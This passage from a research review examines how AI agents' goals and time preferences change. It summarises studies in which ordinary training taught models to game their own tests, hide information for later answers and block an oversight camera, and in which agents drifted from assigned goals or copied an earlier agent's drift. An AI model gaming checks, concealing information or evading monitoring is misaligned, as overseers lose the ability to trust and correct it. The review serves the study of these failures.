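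The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got worse at the real task. MONA prevented this without the overseer having to detect the trick. In a second task, a model could hide information in its first answer for use in its second, and only ordinary training taught it to do so. In a third task, an agent in a simple grid world earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, while a camera checked whether it pushed in more than the designers wanted. Again, only the agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera first.

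An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good long-term plan that looks pointless to the overseer, even if the plan would have earned a high reward. MONA also limits only what its own stage of training can teach. It doesn't remove what a language model has already learned about long-term planning from text, or any preference that came with that knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether their agents learned harmful multi-step strategies, not how they traded reward against delay, so the results don't show that MONA makes a model impatient. An outer loop that selected whole models by their final results could also bring back the incentive to act for later reward, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners with γ = 0.

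### Agents that rewrite their stated values

Steering and training change a model from outside. One experiment let agents change themselves, though it concerned their general values rather than their time preferences. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. At the start of each session, the model read a file containing a short statement of values. An "openness" statement favoured bold changes, while a "conservation" statement favoured proven methods. The other conditions were two more sets of values, a placebo text, and no values.

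In the main experiment, the researchers restored the agent's original statement before every session. In a variation on one programming task, the agent could edit its statement and carry the edits forward. Its scores then depended much less on its starting values. The gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from about 60,400 points to 20,400, as the average for openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242 and the average for conservation rose from 511,544 to 536,851.

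The agents converged only in their scores, which does not show that they came to share values. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the revised statements had grown to several times their original length and become very specific to the task. The new wording may explain part of the change in scores. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement in three longer forms that kept its commitments, all three scored lower than the original.

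In the experiment, the agents didn't protect their stated values from editing. This is only weak evidence against the theorems about goal preservation, because a realistic agent protects the standards by which it judges a change, and there is no evidence that these agents judged changes by their stated values. They may have treated the statements as programming advice and updated them with what they had learned. None of the statements specified a discount function, so what follows is a guess, but if the file had contained a time horizon, an agent might have replaced it with whatever horizon suited the task, much as a meta-gradient algorithm picks the γ that trains the best policy.

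### Drift during long tasks

An agent's aims can also change without any deliberate edit. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" by having models manage a simulated share portfolio. The agent was first given a goal, such as maximising profit, and then received messages from staff and investors urging it to pursue a competing one, such as cutting emissions. All four models drifted to some degree. When the goal was profit and the opening instructions were brief about it, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). More forceful instructions reduced drift a lot, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

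Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, with its record of actions still in view, several continued in the wrong direction. In another version, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main goal. After inheriting a long record from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognised the main goal and put new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

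The drift scores measure which shares an agent buys or holds, not when it wants the benefits, so they can't be used to estimate its discount function. But they suggest how a time preference might change in practice. If a patient model took over a project from an agent that had been cutting corners to finish early, it might copy that behaviour even though its instructions still favoured the long term. This would look like a fall in γ from outside, but the cause would be imitation, and removing the earlier agent's record might be enough to reverse it.

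Restoring an agent's original instructions may not fully restore its behavior. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed a GPT-4.1-mini agent's description of itself from careful to quick and decisive, and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the new character. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4, so 68 percent of the increase remained.

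A preference for quick action is closer to impatience than anything in the share-trading tests, but the two are different, since someone can decide quickly to make a 30-year investment. The memories also recorded that users wanted fast, confident answers, so the agent may have been trying to give them what they wanted rather than keeping an earlier character. With only five test questions and no comparison with neutral memories, the experiment can't separate these explanations. It is still a practical reason to check an agent's memory as well as its instructions after trying to reset its time horizon.

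No published experiment appears to have let a language model choose its own time preference. Liang and colleagues came closest by letting agents edit a statement of values, but the statement did not mention delay. Nobody has offered a model with an orderly discount function a choice between keeping it and adopting another, or measured what the model would give up to prevent a change. The argument that far-sighted agents defend their time preference more strongly therefore remains untested in language models.
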